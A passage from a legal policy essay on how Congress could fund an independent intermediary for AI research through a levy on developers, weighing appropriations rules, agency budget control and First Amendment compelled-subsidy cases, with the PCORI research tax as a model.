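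A levy for an access intermediary could follow the same pattern. Congress would define the intermediary's work and require enough money to pay for it, a private foundation would propose a budget, and an agency would approve it. But the power to approve the budget would also let the agency cut it, just as the SEC can cut the PCAOB's. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably control that decision by replacing the agency's leaders. Congress could avoid both problems by writing the amount into the law, say $60 million a year adjusted for inflation, and leaving the agency only to divide it among developers. The total would then be slow to change if costs rose, and AI computing costs might rise quickly.

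### Spending the money and paying a private body

The Constitution allows the government to spend public money only under an appropriation made by law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, up to a limit set by law. Opponents of the bureau argued that the Constitution required regular votes in Congress. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven votes to two, holding that an appropriation is simply a law that authorizes spending from a particular source for stated purposes. A levy could therefore pay for an intermediary without a yearly vote if the law named the source of the money and the purposes it could be spent on.

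That makes such funding lawful, but it can still be cut or challenged. In July 2025 Congress lowered the bureau's limit from 12% to 6.5% of a measure of the Federal Reserve's expenses, in the same tax and spending package that had earlier included the plan to close the PCAOB. That November the Justice Department argued that the bureau could not draw money while the Federal Reserve was running at a loss, because the law referred to the Federal Reserve's "earnings". A federal judge rejected this reading in December. The dispute is a reason not to link an intermediary's budget to anyone's profits.

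Compelled payments to private bodies raise a harder legal question, because an intermediary would publish research about the companies paying for it. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people pay for speech they disagree with. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), the Supreme Court struck down a compulsory charge on mushroom growers that paid mostly for advertising, because its main purpose was to fund speech and it was not part of a wider scheme regulating the growers. A developer could argue that a levy for published research is also mainly meant to fund speech.

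Four years later, in *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), the court upheld a similar charge on cattle producers for beef advertising, because federal officials controlled the message and so the government itself was speaking. An intermediary could use that defence only if officials approved what its researchers published, which would end its independence.

A better defence comes from *Board of Regents v. Southworth* (2000). Students at the University of Wisconsin objected to a compulsory fee that helped fund political groups they opposed. The court held that a university may charge such a fee if it distributes the money without favouring any viewpoint. An intermediary could argue that it chooses projects on scientific merit, whatever they might find about a developer. Published criteria and scores would be good evidence of this, but a programme that openly looked for damaging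 findings would be harder to defend. Judges might still find research on particular companies too different from student groups for the comparison to help.

Calling the charge a tax is probably the safest course, because taxpayers generally cannot withhold taxes over objections to the research the government funds. Congress took a similar approach in 2010 when it created the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a private nonprofit that funds studies comparing medical treatments. Health insurers, and employers that insure their own staff, pay between $3 and $4 a year for each person covered. The Internal Revenue Service collects this as a tax, and the money goes into a research trust fund. The head of the Government Accountability Office, who works for Congress, appoints most of the institute's board. In 2019 Congress renewed the charge for ten years.

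Under an AI version, developers would not control the money, and the president would not make most of the appointments. It would also be easier to repeal, since a simple majority can usually remove a tax through reconciliation. A levy on AI developers would probably meet more opposition than the medical charge has. Thousands of insurers and employers share the cost of the medical charge, and most of the research it funds concerns treatments that other companies make, whereas AI developers would be paying for studies of their own products.
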